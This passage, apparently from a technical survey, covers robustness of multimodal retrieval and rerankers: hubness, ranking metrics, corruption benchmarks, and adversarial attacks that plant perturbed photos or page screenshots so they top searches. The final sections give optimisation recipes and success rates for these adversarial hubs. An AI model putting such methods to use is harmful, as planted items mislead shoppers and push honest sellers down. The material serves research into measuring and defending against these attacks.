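| C | 0.6079 | 0.5763 | 3rd, then 4th |
| D | 0.5726 | 0.5827 | 4th, then 3rd |
| E | 0.5700 | 0.5898 | 5th, then 2nd |

E's score rose by only 0.02, which alone would have lifted it one place, past D. It rose three places because the altered query also lowered the scores of B and C.

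The average results were much weaker. Over 200 attacks on the top ten products, limited to 100 searches each, the mean tau was 0.187, so 59% of pairs ended up in the desired order, compared with 50% by chance. For the top 25, it was 0.039, or 52%. On Microsoft's Bing visual search, with a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks on the top five reached 0.452, or 73%. Larger perturbation budgets didn't help on SnapShop, because they drove the chosen products out of the 50 results.

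The attack showed that a commercial service was sensitive to invisible changes in 2021, but it was of little use to a seller, who would have to get shoppers to search with a doctored photo, for instance by planting it on a web page.

SnapShop also had many tied scores. For a photo of a machine learning textbook, every result from 22nd to 50th place had the same score. An order attack can't separate such products, but a seller who edited a tied listing and gained even a millionth of a point could in principle jump up to 28 places.

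### Why some items are close to everything

The eBay test suggests that raising an item's rank for ten queries is much harder than for one, because the item's embedding has to be close to all ten. Some items, called hubs, are close to many queries without being manipulated, because of how distances behave in spaces with many dimensions.

Radovanović, Nanopoulos and Ivanović (2010), in *Hubs in Space*, counted how often each point in a dataset appears among the $k$ nearest neighbours of the others, a number they called $N_k$. Each point has exactly $k$ nearest neighbours, so $N_k$ averages $k$, and any hub (a point with a very high $N_k$) must be balanced by points that are rarely or never anyone's neighbour. For 10,000 random points in a cube, the skewness of $N_5$, a measure of lopsidedness that is zero for a symmetrical distribution, was 0.12 in 3 dimensions, 1.54 in 20 and 5.45 in 100.

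The explanation starts with the centre of the data. Take points whose coordinates are independent draws from a standard normal distribution in $d$ dimensions. Their average distance from the centre grows like $\sqrt d$, while the spread of those distances hardly grows at all, so the points form a thin shell. For a point at distance $r$ from the centre, the average squared distance to the others is

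$$r^2+d$$

In 100 dimensions, a typical point has $r\approx10$ and is about $\sqrt{200}\approx14.1$ away from the others. A point two standard deviations nearer the centre has $r\approx8.6$ and is about $\sqrt{174}\approx13.2$ away. The distances from any one point have a standard deviation of only about 0.9, so the inner point is on average about one standard deviation closer to the other points than a typical point is. Nearest neighbours are the few unusually close points, so this difference puts the inner point on a great many nearest-neighbour lists. Radovanović and colleagues proved that this difference in average distance keeps growing with the number of dimensions.

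Real data form clusters, and hubs tend to be near their centres. How strongly hubs form depends on the number of dimensions the data actually use, called the intrinsic dimension, which is often far below the length of the vectors. Across 50 datasets, skewness had a rank correlation of 0.80 with intrinsic dimension and 0.62 with vector length.

They found one notable exception. Normally distributed data did not produce hubs under cosine similarity, which is what most search systems use. The reason is easiest to see from an item's average similarity to all queries. If every vector has length 1, this average is

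$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q} q\cdot x = m\cdot x$$

where $m$ is the mean of the query vectors. Normal data centred on zero point evenly in all directions, so $m$ is close to zero and no item has an advantage. Real embeddings are lopsided, so $m$ is well away from zero and items that point the same way as $m$ are close to everything. *GICDM* (2026) found hubs in all four image encoders it tested, including DINOv3, a recent model from Meta.

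Searching photos with text makes this worse. In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) measured similarities in ImageBind, a model that embeds images, text and sound together. The average similarity was 0.311 between a photo and its own caption, but 0.454 between the centre of the captions and individual captions. A photo near that centre would therefore rank above the correct photo in many searches. In their collection of 5,000 photos and 25,000 captions, each photo would come first for five captions on average, but the biggest natural hub came first for 102. An attacker can deliberately push a photo towards the centre, which has a far larger effect.

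### Counting successes

The simplest measure of an attack is success@k, the share of queries for which the manipulated item appears in the top $k$ results. If $r_q$ is its rank for query $q$, then

$$\text{success@}k=\frac{|\{q: r_q\le k\}|}{|Q|}$$

Zhuang and colleagues report that a single manipulated screenshot entered the top ten for 41.9% of queries with the DSE retriever and 26.4% with ColPali. When they tested on small groups of known queries, they started from pages at the bottom of the ranking, around 1.2 millionth place, so practically all the success there must be due to the attack. For ordinary product listings, the baseline can matter a great deal. In *GEO-Bench*, a comparison of attacks on text-only rankers, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that 9% of their target items were already in first place before any edit, so they also separately count the items that an edit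 moves into first place.

Zhang, Suya and colleagues use "Recall@k" for two measures, which can cause confusion. They report it for the relevant photos, where a high value is good for shoppers, and for the planted photo, where a high value is good for the attacker. When only one item is planted, the second measure is the same as success@k.

Success@k treats first and tenth place alike. The mean reciprocal rank (MRR) of the attack rewards places near the top:

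$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{r_q}$$

The choice of measure can decide which attack looks stronger. Suppose one attack puts a product in first place for half of all queries and 1,000th place for the rest, while another puts it in 12th place every time. The first attack, which a seller would prefer, does better on success@10 (50% versus 0%) and MRR (0.50 versus 0.08) but far worse on average rank (500.5 versus 12).

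Recommender systems have users instead of queries, so the corresponding measure is the exposure rate:

$$\text{ER@}K=\frac{|\{u: t\in \text{top}_K(u)\}|}{|U|}$$

The exposure rate, ER@$K$, is the share of users in $U$ whose top $K$ recommendations include the target item $t$. If an attack raises the number of users who see a product in their top ten from 200 to 3,000 out of 100,000, ER@10 rises from 0.2% to 3%. Each user still sees only ten products, so the exposure rates of all products always add up to 10 (1,000%), and any increase for the target lowers the total for the other products by the same amount.

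### Rank change and its ceiling

Rank change is the rank after an intervention minus the rank before, so a negative number is a promotion. The best possible value depends on which items the experimenter chose to promote.

Take a list of ten and make each item the target in turn. A perfect attack always puts its target first. The item in tenth place then changes by −9, the item in ninth by −8, and so on down to the item in first place, which can't rise and changes by 0. The average is

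$$\frac{0-1-2-\dots-9}{10}=-4.5$$

In a list of ten, an attack that moved its targets to random places would have an average rank change of 0, because the targets' average rank would be 5.5 both before and after the attack. The largest possible average improvement in a list of $n$ items is a change of $-(n-1)/2$, which happens when every target moves to first place. An average change of −3 is therefore two thirds of the possible effect in a list of ten, but only 12% in a list of 50.

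If the experimenter always promotes the last item in a list of ten, the best possible score is −9 and random placement averages −4.5. A score of −4.5 can therefore result from a perfect attack in a paper that targets every item, or from random placement in a paper that targets only the last. This is a good reason to use every item as a target, as Nimase and colleagues do with 729 items. They also divide the number of places gained by the maximum possible for the list's length, which makes lists of different lengths comparable. On that scale, promoting each item in a list of ten to first place gives an average of 0.5, not 1.

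### Who loses

Average rank change also hides what happens to everyone else. When the item in tenth place moves to first, each of the other nine drops by one place, which sounds trivial. But shoppers pay much more attention to some places than to others. A common assumption, borrowed from standard measures of search quality, is that the item at rank $r$ gets exposure

$$w(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

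| Place before | Place after | Exposure before | Exposure after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 1st | 0.289 | 1.000 | +0.711 |
| 1st | 2nd | 1.000 | 0.631 | −0.369 |
| 2nd | 3rd | 0.631 | 0.500 | −0.131 |
| 3rd | 4th | 0.500 | 0.431 | −0.069 |
| 4th to 9th, together | 5th to 10th | 2.124 | 1.982 | −0.142 |

The attack transfers 0.711 units, or 16% of the page's total exposure, and just over half of that comes from the former top item. An item gains slightly more by moving from second to first (0.369, for a rank change of −1) than by moving from tenth to second (0.342, for a rank change of −8). If attention falls off faster, as $1/r$, the attack transfers 31% of the total. Real curves depend on the shop and the screen, so a platform should estimate them from its own clicks.

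An attack may also harm shoppers, but whether researchers detect this depends on the measure they use. In the test by Zhang, Suya and colleagues, one planted photo cut Recall@1 for the relevant photos from 48.4% to 10.9%, because the planted photo usually took first place. Recall@10 fell only from 81.0% to 79.8%, because the right photo had usually dropped by just one place. The attack would look nearly harmless if only Recall@10 were reported.

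None of these measures show whether the promoted item fits the query well enough to justify its new rank. In a search for shoes, a rank change of −9 could describe an excellent shoe that the model had ranked too low or an irrelevant item such as a teapot. To distinguish these cases, an experimenter needs separate judgements of how well each item fits the query.

### Shuffling the list

Listwise rerankers introduce another source of error because their rankings depend on the order in which the prompt lists the candidates, even though that order should be irrelevant. Bito, Ren and He (2026), in *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking*, gave three small language models the same 25 films or books in 20 different orders. They read the rankings directly from the models' probabilities, so the order of the list was the only source of randomness. Kendall's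 tau between the resulting rankings averaged between 0.58 and 0.70, which means that reshuffling the input reversed 45 to 63 of the 300 pairs on average.

An experiment that ranks a list once before an edit and once after it, with the items given to the model in a different order the second time, could therefore find a large rank change even if the edit had no effect. Keeping the order fixed removes this error, but the result might then hold only for that order. For example, an edit that works when the target comes last in the prompt may fail when it comes first.

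The solution is to use many random orders, and the same ones before and after the edit. Nimase and colleagues run ten orders for each version and take the target's median rank. Suppose a target's rank varies between orders with a standard deviation of two places. A single comparison between two unrelated orders then has an error of about 2.8 places, which is large compared with a ceiling of 4.5. Averaging ten such comparisons cuts the error to about 0.9, and using matching orders should cut it further.

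Like position, the labels that identify candidates in a prompt are arbitrary, and a model may favour some of them. *Multi-view-guided Passage Reranking with Large Language Models* (2025) therefore tests labels separately from candidate order. Nimase and colleagues found that differences in the evaluation script alone could change an attack's measured gain five-fold, so gains from studies with different prompts and scripts are not safely comparable.

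Bito and colleagues show that rankings can depend heavily on prompt order even when top results are spread more evenly across prompt positions. One correction method evened out the spread but left the rankings almost unrelated from one order to the next, with a tau below 0.13. Combining three shuffled rankings into one raised tau to between 0.72 and 0.80, though this still left a good deal of noise.

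Another approach is to design a reranker so that the order of the candidates doesn't affect its ranking. The same team's *One Pass, Any Order* (2026) describes a reranker that restricts which parts of the prompt can influence each other and gives all candidates the same positional information. Its rankings were almost identical however the list was shuffled. Embedding models and pointwise rerankers don't have this problem because they score each item independently of the others.

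## Benchmarks with poor photos, mistyped questions and unfamiliar data

Researchers usually measure ordinary robustness by damaging the inputs of an existing benchmark and running the same search again. Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) provided an early example for models that combine images and text in *Benchmarking Robustness of Multimodal Image-Text Models under Distribution Shift*. They altered images in 17 ways, including noise, blur, snow, JPEG compression and stylisation that breaks up shapes and textures. They altered text in 16 ways, from adding keyboard typos to translating a sentence into another language and back. They used an automatic similarity score to remove altered text whose meaning had changed too much.

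They reported the relative loss,

$$\text{MMI}=\frac{s_c-s_p}{s_c}$$

where $s_c$ is the score on clean inputs and $s_p$ the score on damaged ones. By this measure a model that falls from 50% to 45% is more robust (a loss of 10%) than one that falls from 80% to 68% (15%), though most shops would still prefer the model at 68%.

All the models tested got worse at matching photos with captions, and changes to images did more harm than changes to text. Zoom blur was the most harmful image change for most models. Among text changes, typos did more harm than changes to words or whole sentences. CLIP without fine-tuning declined the least, possibly because its training data was large and varied. The models tested predate VLM embedding models, and each query was a photo or a caption, never both.

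### A controlled test of photos with questions

Every SnapBench query combines a photo with a question. Chen and colleagues tested 16 retrievers (four dual encoders and twelve VLM embedding models) on 1,145 queries and a gallery of 9,085 captioned images. Ten annotators judged about 34,000 pairs of a query and a candidate image. The gallery contains only correct answers and near misses, so a model can't succeed just by recognising the photo's general subject, such as a flower.

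The 53 corruption conditions consist of 15 kinds of damage to the photo, each at three severities, and 8 kinds of damage to the question. For example, cropping keeps 90%, 65% or 40% of the photo, and rotation turns it by 10, 45 or 180 degrees. Only the query changes, not the target, gallery or labels, so a fall in Recall@1 must come from the damage rather than from a harder set of queries.

The table shows Recall@1, in per cent, for seven of the models. The last column averages six combinations of photo and question damage.

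| Model | Clean photo and question | Clean photo alone | Photo severely cropped or shrunk | Photo with severe quality loss | Photo and question both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ops-MM-7B | 79.1 | 80.5 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 72.1 |
| GME-7B | 68.0 | 76.3 | 54.1 | 58.5 | 27.0 |
| SigLIP-SO400M | 67.0 | 82.6 | 41.7 | 53.4 | 57.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B | 65.5 | 83.8 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 49.0 |
| GME-2B | 61.8 | 65.4 | 53.2 | 53.4 | 24.0 |
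| VLM2Vec-Full | 57.6 | 62.4 | 42.4 | 48.0 | 67.2 |
| CLIP-ViT-L/14 | 49.5 | 73.5 | 30.7 | 37.8 | 22.9 |

### Damaged photos

Damage to the photo lowered mean Recall@1 across the 16 models from 63.2 to 57.9. Most of that loss came from severe damage, which lowered recall by 11.2 points, compared with 3.8 for moderate damage and 0.8 for mild damage. Among the severe conditions, cropping and shrinking reduced recall by 16.3 points, quality loss such as blur and darkness by 12.5, overlays such as watermarks by 10.9, and geometric changes by 5.2.

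Some of the severe photos may be too damaged for anyone to use. When Chen and colleagues showed people 750 of them, they could identify the target in only 10% of the photos with heavy cropping, shrinking, darkening, mosaics or watermarks, compared with 95% of those with compression, motion blur or rotation. The team concludes that the harshest conditions mostly test whether the photo still contains enough information to identify the target. But Ops-MM-7B put a correct item first for 71% of the severely cropped or shrunken photos, presumably by matching colours, backgrounds and other traces that wouldn't help a person identify the object. Such traces would probably be less useful in a shop with millions of similar products than in a gallery of 9,085 images.

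The errors fit this explanation. At a slightly lower resolution, one search for a phone returned the same model in a different colour. When a mosaic covered a car key, the top result was a wrong item with a similar background.

Clean accuracy partly predicts robustness in Chen and colleagues' results, although they stress that it does not. Averaged over all the conditions that damage one input, the four best models on clean queries remain the top four in the same order, and SigLIP-SO400M drops from fifth to seventh. The order changes more under severe damage. SigLIP-SO400M, for instance, is 5 points ahead of GME-2B on clean queries but 11 points behind it when the photo is badly cropped or shrunk. An operator who expects a particular problem should therefore test for it.

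### Why typos barely mattered

Altering the question had almost no effect on the combined search. Mean Recall@1 was 63.5 with altered characters, 63.7 with altered words and 63.9 with altered sentences, all slightly above the score without alterations.

Typos can still hurt the models' performance. When Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B searched the captions with the question alone, its Recall@1 fell from 23.2 to 15.2 with typos and to 8.3 with sentence-level changes. In the combined search, its score rose from 65.5 to 69.6 with the same sentence-level changes, one of which replaces the whole question with "What is this?" A question such as "What kind of fish is this?" fits every fish in the gallery, so garbling it removes almost no information that would help find the right one.

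When searching images without captions, all 16 models did better with the photo alone than with the photo and question together, by about 11 points on average. Chen and colleagues call this effect coarse-text drag. A vague question raises the scores of many items in the right category, which can push one of them above the item that best matches the photo.

The question does affect the embeddings, however. *Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026) found that paraphrasing a question moved the embeddings of Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B further than small changes to the image did. Chen and colleagues likewise found that the two Qwen embedding models gave only about 3% of their attention to the image when the input included a question, with or without errors. So "neglect" of the text here means that these systems get little useful information from the question, even when it changes the embedding a lot.

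To test whether vagueness causes the harm, the team replaced the questions with labels such as "A tulip." This cut GME-7B's loss relative to the photo alone from 7.7 points to 0.2. The result supports their explanation, but a user who could already name the object would have little need to ask. Even naming the object brought no gain over the photo alone. On 69 other queries whose wording helped distinguish the target, the average loss shrank by only 1.3 points. The team had picked those queries partly because a photo-only search had failed on them, which would make the text look more useful than it is.

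Changes to a query's text matter much more when the query is only text. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tested text-only search on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web questions. Replacing words with synonyms lowered ranking quality by 22 to 27%, and paraphrasing by 13 to 20%.

### Damage to both inputs

If damage to the photo lowers Recall@1 by $d_I$ and damage to the question lowers it by $d_T$, the simplest guess is that both together lower it by $d_I+d_T$. Chen and colleagues measured the difference between the actual loss $d_{IT}$ and this guess:

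$$\gamma=d_{IT}-(d_I+d_T)$$

On average the separate losses added up to 6.0 points, while the combined loss was 13.6, so $\gamma$ was 7.6. The order of the models also changed a lot. GME-7B fell from fourth place to thirteenth, and VLM2Vec-Full rose from thirteenth to fifth because its Recall@1 went up by nearly 10 points.

These extremes look suspicious. Judging by the separate tests, compressing the photo and inserting a stray letter in the question should together have lowered GME-7B's score by about one point. The score fell by 48.5 points, and the excess was just as large at the mildest compression. Turning the photo and replacing the question with "What is this?" lowered the same model's score by only 6.1 points. The detailed results for joint damage also start from different clean scores for several models, such as 77.8 instead of 64.6 for Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B. Some of the effect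 may therefore come from differences in how the tests encoded the queries. Without the two GME models, the average of $\gamma$ falls to 3.5 points.

Combinations of image corruptions are still worth testing in addition to single ones. *How Robust is OCR-Reasoning?* (2026) applied pairs of corruptions to a test of reading text in images. Pixelation and snow together lowered GPT-5.1's score by 12.7 points, 1.9 times the sum of the losses from each alone. Of the nine pairs with a defined ratio, six reduced scores by more than the sum of the separate losses and three by less.

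### Reweighting the photo and the question

Since a fixed combination gives vague questions too much influence, Chen and colleagues propose MOOR, a method that sets new weights for every query. It needs no training and uses only the retriever's own embeddings:

1. Standardise the embeddings, a step called whitening. For each number in an embedding, subtract its mean over the gallery and divide by its standard deviation, then rescale the whole embedding to length 1. This removes the shared direction that gives hubs their advantage.
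2. Score every gallery item in four ways: photo against photo, question against caption, photo against caption, and question against photo.
3. Calculate the correlation $r$ between the photo-photo scores and each of the other three sets, and turn it into a gate:

$$g=\max(0,r)^2\,\max(0,1-r)^2$$

4. Give the photo-photo scores a weight equal to their variance, and every other set its variance times $g$. Scores that hardly differ between items therefore count for little.
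5. Rank the items by the weighted average.

The gate peaks at 0.0625 when $r=0.5$. It falls to about 0.026 at $r=0.8$, where the extra scores mostly repeat what the photo already shows. It is zero when the extra scores are unrelated to the photo-photo scores or contradict them.

MOOR raised CLIP's Recall@1 on clean queries from 49.5 to 76.2 and Qwen3-VL-Embedding-8B's from 65.5 to 85.1. Ops-MM-7B gained only 1.5 points, and it lost 7.4 points when the photo was severely cropped or shrunk.

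Most of this improvement comes from giving the question very little weight. If all four sets of scores had equal variance, the three that involve text could together never have more than 16% of the weight. In the experiments, their share averaged 6.5% on clean queries and reached only 7.2% under the worst damage, so MOOR barely shifts towards the text when the photo is badly damaged. MOOR averaged 69.8 over all conditions, compared with 60.7 for equal weights after whitening, but a whitened baseline that used the same weights for every query reached 69.4. Choosing the best weight for each query with knowledge of the right answer would give 80.1, so better ways of judging when a question is useful could still help considerably.

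Another option is to repair the photo before searching. *Fix Before Search* (2026) trains a small VLM to choose image-editing tools and reports that the skill carried over to three embedding models.

### Unfamiliar queries and hidden objects

Distribution shift can make retrieval less accurate even when the photo is clear. Li, Yang and Peng (2025), in *Toward Robust and Harmonious Adaptation for Cross-modal Retrieval*, call it query shift when it affects a stream of queries. They built 20 benchmarks, some with synthetic damage and others with real changes of domain, such as fashion products and satellite images. They found that query shift moves the embeddings of different queries closer together and, as a group, further from the gallery. Both changes make it harder to pick out the right item.

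Their remedy, REST, is a form of test-time adaptation, which means that the model keeps adjusting itself to incoming queries without being told the right answers. For each batch, usually of 64 queries, REST treats the top result as a provisional answer and updates a small part of the network, the normalisation layers. The update spreads the queries apart, strengthens matches that already look confident, and ignores very uncertain ones. It also minimises

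$$L_G=(\Delta_T-\Delta_S)^2$$

where $\Delta_T$ is the distance between the average query and the average gallery item in the current data, and $\Delta_S$ is an estimate of the same distance for familiar data. Closing the gap completely can make retrieval worse, so REST aims for the familiar distance instead of zero.

Adaptation can make a model lose earlier abilities, so an update that suits a batch of fashion photos may worsen searches for landscapes. REST compares each update with the direction that would keep the model's predictions close to the original ones, and removes any part of the update that conflicts with that direction. On the benchmarks with synthetic damage, most older adaptation methods, built for classifiers, helped retrieval only slightly or made it worse, and REST clearly beat them. Operators should still be careful with such methods, because anyone who can send many queries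 can in principle influence how the model changes.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SPARC*, deal with queries in which something is missing. They trained a small network $g$ that moves the embedding $z$ of an incomplete query towards the embedding of the complete one. The search then uses a mixture of the two,

$$z'=\frac{(1-\beta)\,z+\beta\,g(z)}{\|(1-\beta)\,z+\beta\,g(z)\|}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. Training also penalises any move that reduces a correct candidate's lead over the best wrong one. CLIP itself stays unchanged, and so does the index.

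The next table gives Recall@1 for finding the right caption on Flickr30K, a collection of everyday photos, when a block hides the centre of each photo. TCR is an earlier version of REST.

| Version of CLIP | Whole photo | 25% hidden | 50% hidden | 75% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 79.3 | 54.1 | 36.7 | 17.5 |
| TCR | 79.1 | 62.2 | 43.0 | 22.7 |
| Fine-tuned | 78.0 | 66.0 | 52.4 | 29.0 |
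| SPARC | 80.4 | 70.9 | 52.5 | 30.2 |

Hiding a quarter of the photo lowered the unmodified model's score by 25 points, a far larger drop than moderate damage caused in the SnapBench models. SPARC recovered about two thirds of that loss, and ordinary fine-tuning recovered nearly half. With half the photo hidden, fine-tuning did almost as well as SPARC. Performance also fell when a caption served as the query and a quarter of its words were deleted. The unmodified model's Recall@1 for finding the photo dropped from 58.9 to 41.2, while SPARC reached 51.8.

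Mao and colleagues also tested what information the embeddings lost when they removed half of a photo or caption. They used queries that CLIP had originally matched correctly and whose category could be read from the embedding. In 22 to 31% of cases, the category was still readable after the removal but the correct match no longer ranked first. The embedding of a damaged shoe photo can therefore still identify it as a shoe but lose the details a shop's search needs to distinguish it from other shoes.

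There is less evidence about languages other than English. SnapBench has only English questions, and a filter rejected any that contained Chinese characters, although Tencent's own users presumably write mostly in Chinese. In MIEB, VLM-based models beat CLIP-style ones on multilingual tasks. This is encouraging, but the comparison is between different models on clean inputs, so a shop can't use it to work out how much accuracy it would lose by moving from English to Thai, or whether typos do more harm in one script than another.

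### Scanned pages and rephrased questions

*Lost in OCR Translation?* (Most, Winjum and colleagues, 2025) tests document search on pages with real damage. The researchers collected 4,196 pages from the US Department of Energy's archives and sorted them by hand into four levels of quality. They compared ColQwen2, a successor to ColPali that searches page images directly, with a system that first used a much larger model, Llama 3.2 90B, to convert each page to text. The figures are Recall@5 in per cent.

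| Page quality | ColQwen2, all pages | ColQwen2, without slides | Llama text, all pages | Llama text, without slides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital original | 40.6 | 28.3 | 64.2 | 53.2 |
| Clean scan | 35.7 | 34.8 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
| Flawed scan | 30.0 | 30.0 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Nearly illegible | 31.1 | 31.1 | 59.3 | 59.3 |

The quality levels contain different documents, so comparing them mixes the effect of scan quality with that of content. SnapBench avoids this problem by damaging the same photo. Across all pages, image search appears to lose almost a quarter of its recall as quality declines, but about two thirds of the questions on digital originals concerned slides. Without the slides, ColQwen2 does worse on those originals than on nearly illegible scans. Between clean and nearly illegible scans, again excluding slides, both systems lost around a tenth of their recall.

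Familiarity with the material made a much bigger difference. On a set of cleaner pages from ViDoRe, the benchmark released with ColPali, ColQwen2 reached 66.7% and the text system 40.6%. ColQwen2 had been trained on similar questions and pages. On the Energy Department's pages, which were new to it, ColQwen2 reached 35.5% and the text system 63.6%. The size of the Llama model contributed to this reversal, and the questions may have too, because a text-only model wrote them. Newer page retrievers may well do better, but a high score on a benchmark that resembles the training data is weak evidence of how well a retriever will work on an unfamiliar archive.

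Rephrasing is a problem for document search too. For *REAL-MM-RAG*, Wasserman, Pony and colleagues (2025) had a VLM write questions about some 8,000 pages of IBM reports and slides. A language model then reworded each question at three levels, from changing a few words to restructuring the sentence. The retrievers tested struggled with the reworded questions, which suggests that they had relied partly on matching the page's wording. Training on reworded questions helped.

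The IBM team also found serious labeling errors in older benchmarks. Annotators checked a sample of ColQwen's apparent mistakes on ViDoRe and judged that 87% of the retrieved pages did answer the question, compared with 32% on REAL-MM-RAG. With labels like ViDoRe's, a retriever that picks a different correct page when a question is reworded would wrongly appear fragile.

### From simulated damage to real use

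Simulated damage can easily be milder than real damage. *When Harness Beats Scale, and When Reading Beats Both* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce the poor scans in a test of document question answering by turning clean PDFs into grey, low-resolution images with a stamp across each page. Common words such as "the" made up 35% of the text that software extracted from a typical clean document, 24% after the simulated damage and 15% for the real scans, so the simulation reproduced a little over half of the drop. A VLM's score fell only 7 points on the simulated scans, from 82.5% to 75.6%. It did far worse on the real scans, partly because those documents were also longer and dirtier.

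In one of two checks against real use, Chen and colleagues ran automatic tests on 5,000 uploads to a Tencent search service. The tests found a problem with only the photo in 23.5% of uploads, only the question in 12.4%, and both in 34.7%. Damage to both inputs was therefore the most common case, and it is the one for which SnapBench's results are least certain.

They then tested the 16 models on 200 other real uploads. Cropping and quality loss again did the most harm, causing losses of 12.4 and 9.8 points, and the models' robustness ranking had a correlation of 0.83 with the ranking from simulated damage. The 47 queries with problems in both inputs showed an extra loss of 6.2 points. These results support the general pattern well, but the exact sizes of the losses are less certain because there were only 50 photos of each type and a blurred upload has no sharp version to compare it with.

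The clean half of SnapBench is further from real use. Its photos come from a private collection of web images, not from phones, and the team kept only those with a clearly identifiable main object. Annotators saw only candidates selected by private retrieval systems, so the gallery would not normally include a correct image that those systems missed.

SnapBench's questions are the larger concern. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them under instructions to name only a broad category, never a brand or a specific identity. These rules keep the questions from giving away the answer, but they also make every question vague, and the harm from vague questions is one of the benchmark's main findings. Real shoppers ask vague questions too, but they also ask for the same shirt in blue, or how to restore the rusty knife in the picture. A system that followed SnapBench's results and largely ignored the text would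 fail those shoppers, and a typo in "blue" could matter a great deal.

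## Experiments that add adversarial images to a search index

SnapBench damages the user's photo and leaves the index unchanged. A dishonest seller or publisher, by contrast, can upload images but cannot edit other people's queries. In most of the experiments below, the attacker alters an image unrelated to the target queries and adds it to the collection. The retriever stays unchanged, so if the image reaches the top of the results, the alteration must be the cause.

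### One photo for thousands of searches

In December 2024, Zhang, Suya and colleagues first reported a way to turn almost any photo or sound clip into an adversarial hub, an item altered so that it lies close to a great many queries. The attacker collects a sample $Q$ of likely queries and averages their embeddings:

$$c=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{q}{\|q\|}$$

Projected gradient descent then looks for the change $\delta$ to a photo $x$ that brings the photo's embedding $f(x+\delta)$ closest to this centre, within the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$:

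$$\max_{\delta}\;\cos\big(f(x+\delta),\,c\big)\quad\text{with every}\;|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

The attacker doesn't need to know what else is in the collection. Optimizing the photo toward one average also takes much less computation than comparing it with every query at each step.

The attack works partly because the photo doesn't have to get very close to the centre. A photo's average similarity to the queries equals its similarity to the centre multiplied by the queries' average similarity to the centre (0.454 in ImageBind). The altered photos reached an average of 0.392, so their similarity to the centre must have been about 0.86. A similarity of 0.69, which is an angle of about 47 degrees from the centre, would have been enough to equal the average similarity between a photo and its own caption (0.311).

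With 100 sample captions and a budget of 16/255, a single planted photo came first for 21,136 of 25,000 captions (85%), while the biggest natural hub came first for only 102. Using more sample captions barely helped. With a budget of 8/255, the planted photo still came first for 63% of captions, and raising the budget to 64/255 increased this only to 92%.

Searches that used a photo as the query were harder to attack than text searches. In a collection of 200 bird pictures, the planted photo came first for only 5.5% of queries. It reached the top ten for 88%, whereas a photo placed at random would do so for about 5%. Photo queries are probably harder to attack because ImageBind keeps photos and texts in separate regions. A photo has an average similarity of 0.292 to other photos but only 0.014 to texts. Even correct photos are therefore not very similar to a text query, and a planted photo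 can beat them by moving towards the texts. Moving towards the texts doesn't help when the query is a photo.

### Hubs for a single subject

A universal hub, which appears for any query, suits a spammer or a vandal, but it is easy to notice. A seller would do better with a concept-specific hub, which appears only for searches about one subject. The method is the same except that $Q$ contains only queries about that subject.

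Zhang, Suya and colleagues chose these queries in two ways. The first was to take all captions containing a particular word. The hub came first for 28.6% of those captions and reached the top ten for 61.7%, compared with 0.7% of all captions. Captions that share a word can describe very different scenes, so no single image can be close to all of them. The second was to take clusters of captions with similar embeddings, such as captions about outdoor adventures. The hub came first for every caption in these clusters, but also for 8.6% of all captions.

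These figures are for known queries, because the team built and tested the attack on the same captions. The team also built hubs from descriptions of videos and tested them on the photo captions. Cluster-based hubs came first for 91% of the captions in their cluster, while universal hubs came first for only 36%. The clustering used both sets of captions, which helped the attack somewhat. Even so, an attacker who knows roughly what people search for probably doesn't need their exact words. Concept-specific hubs are also harder to remove with the usual corrections for natural hubs.

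### Three ways to alter a page

Zhuang and colleagues attacked two retrievers of page images, the single-vector DSE and the multi-vector ColPali. They compared three methods of altering a screenshot:

- **Direct:** The attack changes the page's own pixels by following the gradient. To limit the damage, it can change only the most influential pixels at each step, for example the top 1%. The choice is made afresh at each of 3,000 steps, so far more than 1% of the pixels may change in total.
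- **Noise:** The page stays fixed while the attack computes a separate layer of noise to add to it. The result looks blurry, as if the page hadn't finished loading.
- **Margin:** The attack shrinks the page slightly, puts a white border around it and changes only the border. All the original content stays readable, but the border fills with conspicuous noise.

Making one image took about 10 minutes for DSE and 20 for ColPali on an H100, a type of chip common in data centres.

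The team started the attack from the 100 Wikipedia screenshots, out of 1.2 million, that ranked lowest across the test queries. This is a hard test but an artificial one, because a real seller's listing would normally be related to the queries it targets.

### From known queries to unfamiliar collections

The easiest test used ten groups of ten queries. Each group had one real query and nine similar ones written by ChatGPT. All three methods put each of the 100 pages first for every query in every group, with both retrievers. But each attack was tested on the same ten queries it was built for, so the results don't show how well it would work on a new wording.

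The team next measured that kind of generalisation on a much larger scale, using about 30,000 queries to train the attack and 3,610 unseen queries to test it. The table shows the percentage of unseen queries for which a single planted page reached each part of the results.

| Retriever and method | First place | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSE, direct | 11.8 | 32.4 | 41.9 | 70.0 |
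| DSE, noise | 11.4 | 31.9 | 41.0 | 69.0 |
| DSE, margin | 10.8 | 30.9 | 40.0 | 68.0 |
| ColPali, direct | 10.3 | 20.5 | 26.4 | 52.0 |
| ColPali, noise | 2.1 | 5.9 | 8.9 | 27.9 |
| ColPali, margin | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.9 | 28.3 |

Reaching the top 100 matters when a reranker processes the shortlist. A reranker that analyzes the page in detail may reject an irrelevant one, but Zhuang and colleagues did not test this. The choice of starting page made almost no difference. With the direct method on DSE, success in the top ten varied by about 0.1 percentage points between pages, so the computed pattern evidently affected the ranking more than the page's subject did.

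ColPali was easier to attack than DSE when the attacker knew the queries and harder when the attacker didn't. Late interaction probably explains both results. ColPali scores each query word separately, so an attacker can devote a few patches to the words that ten similar queries share, but a thousand patches can't cover all the words in 30,000 varied queries.

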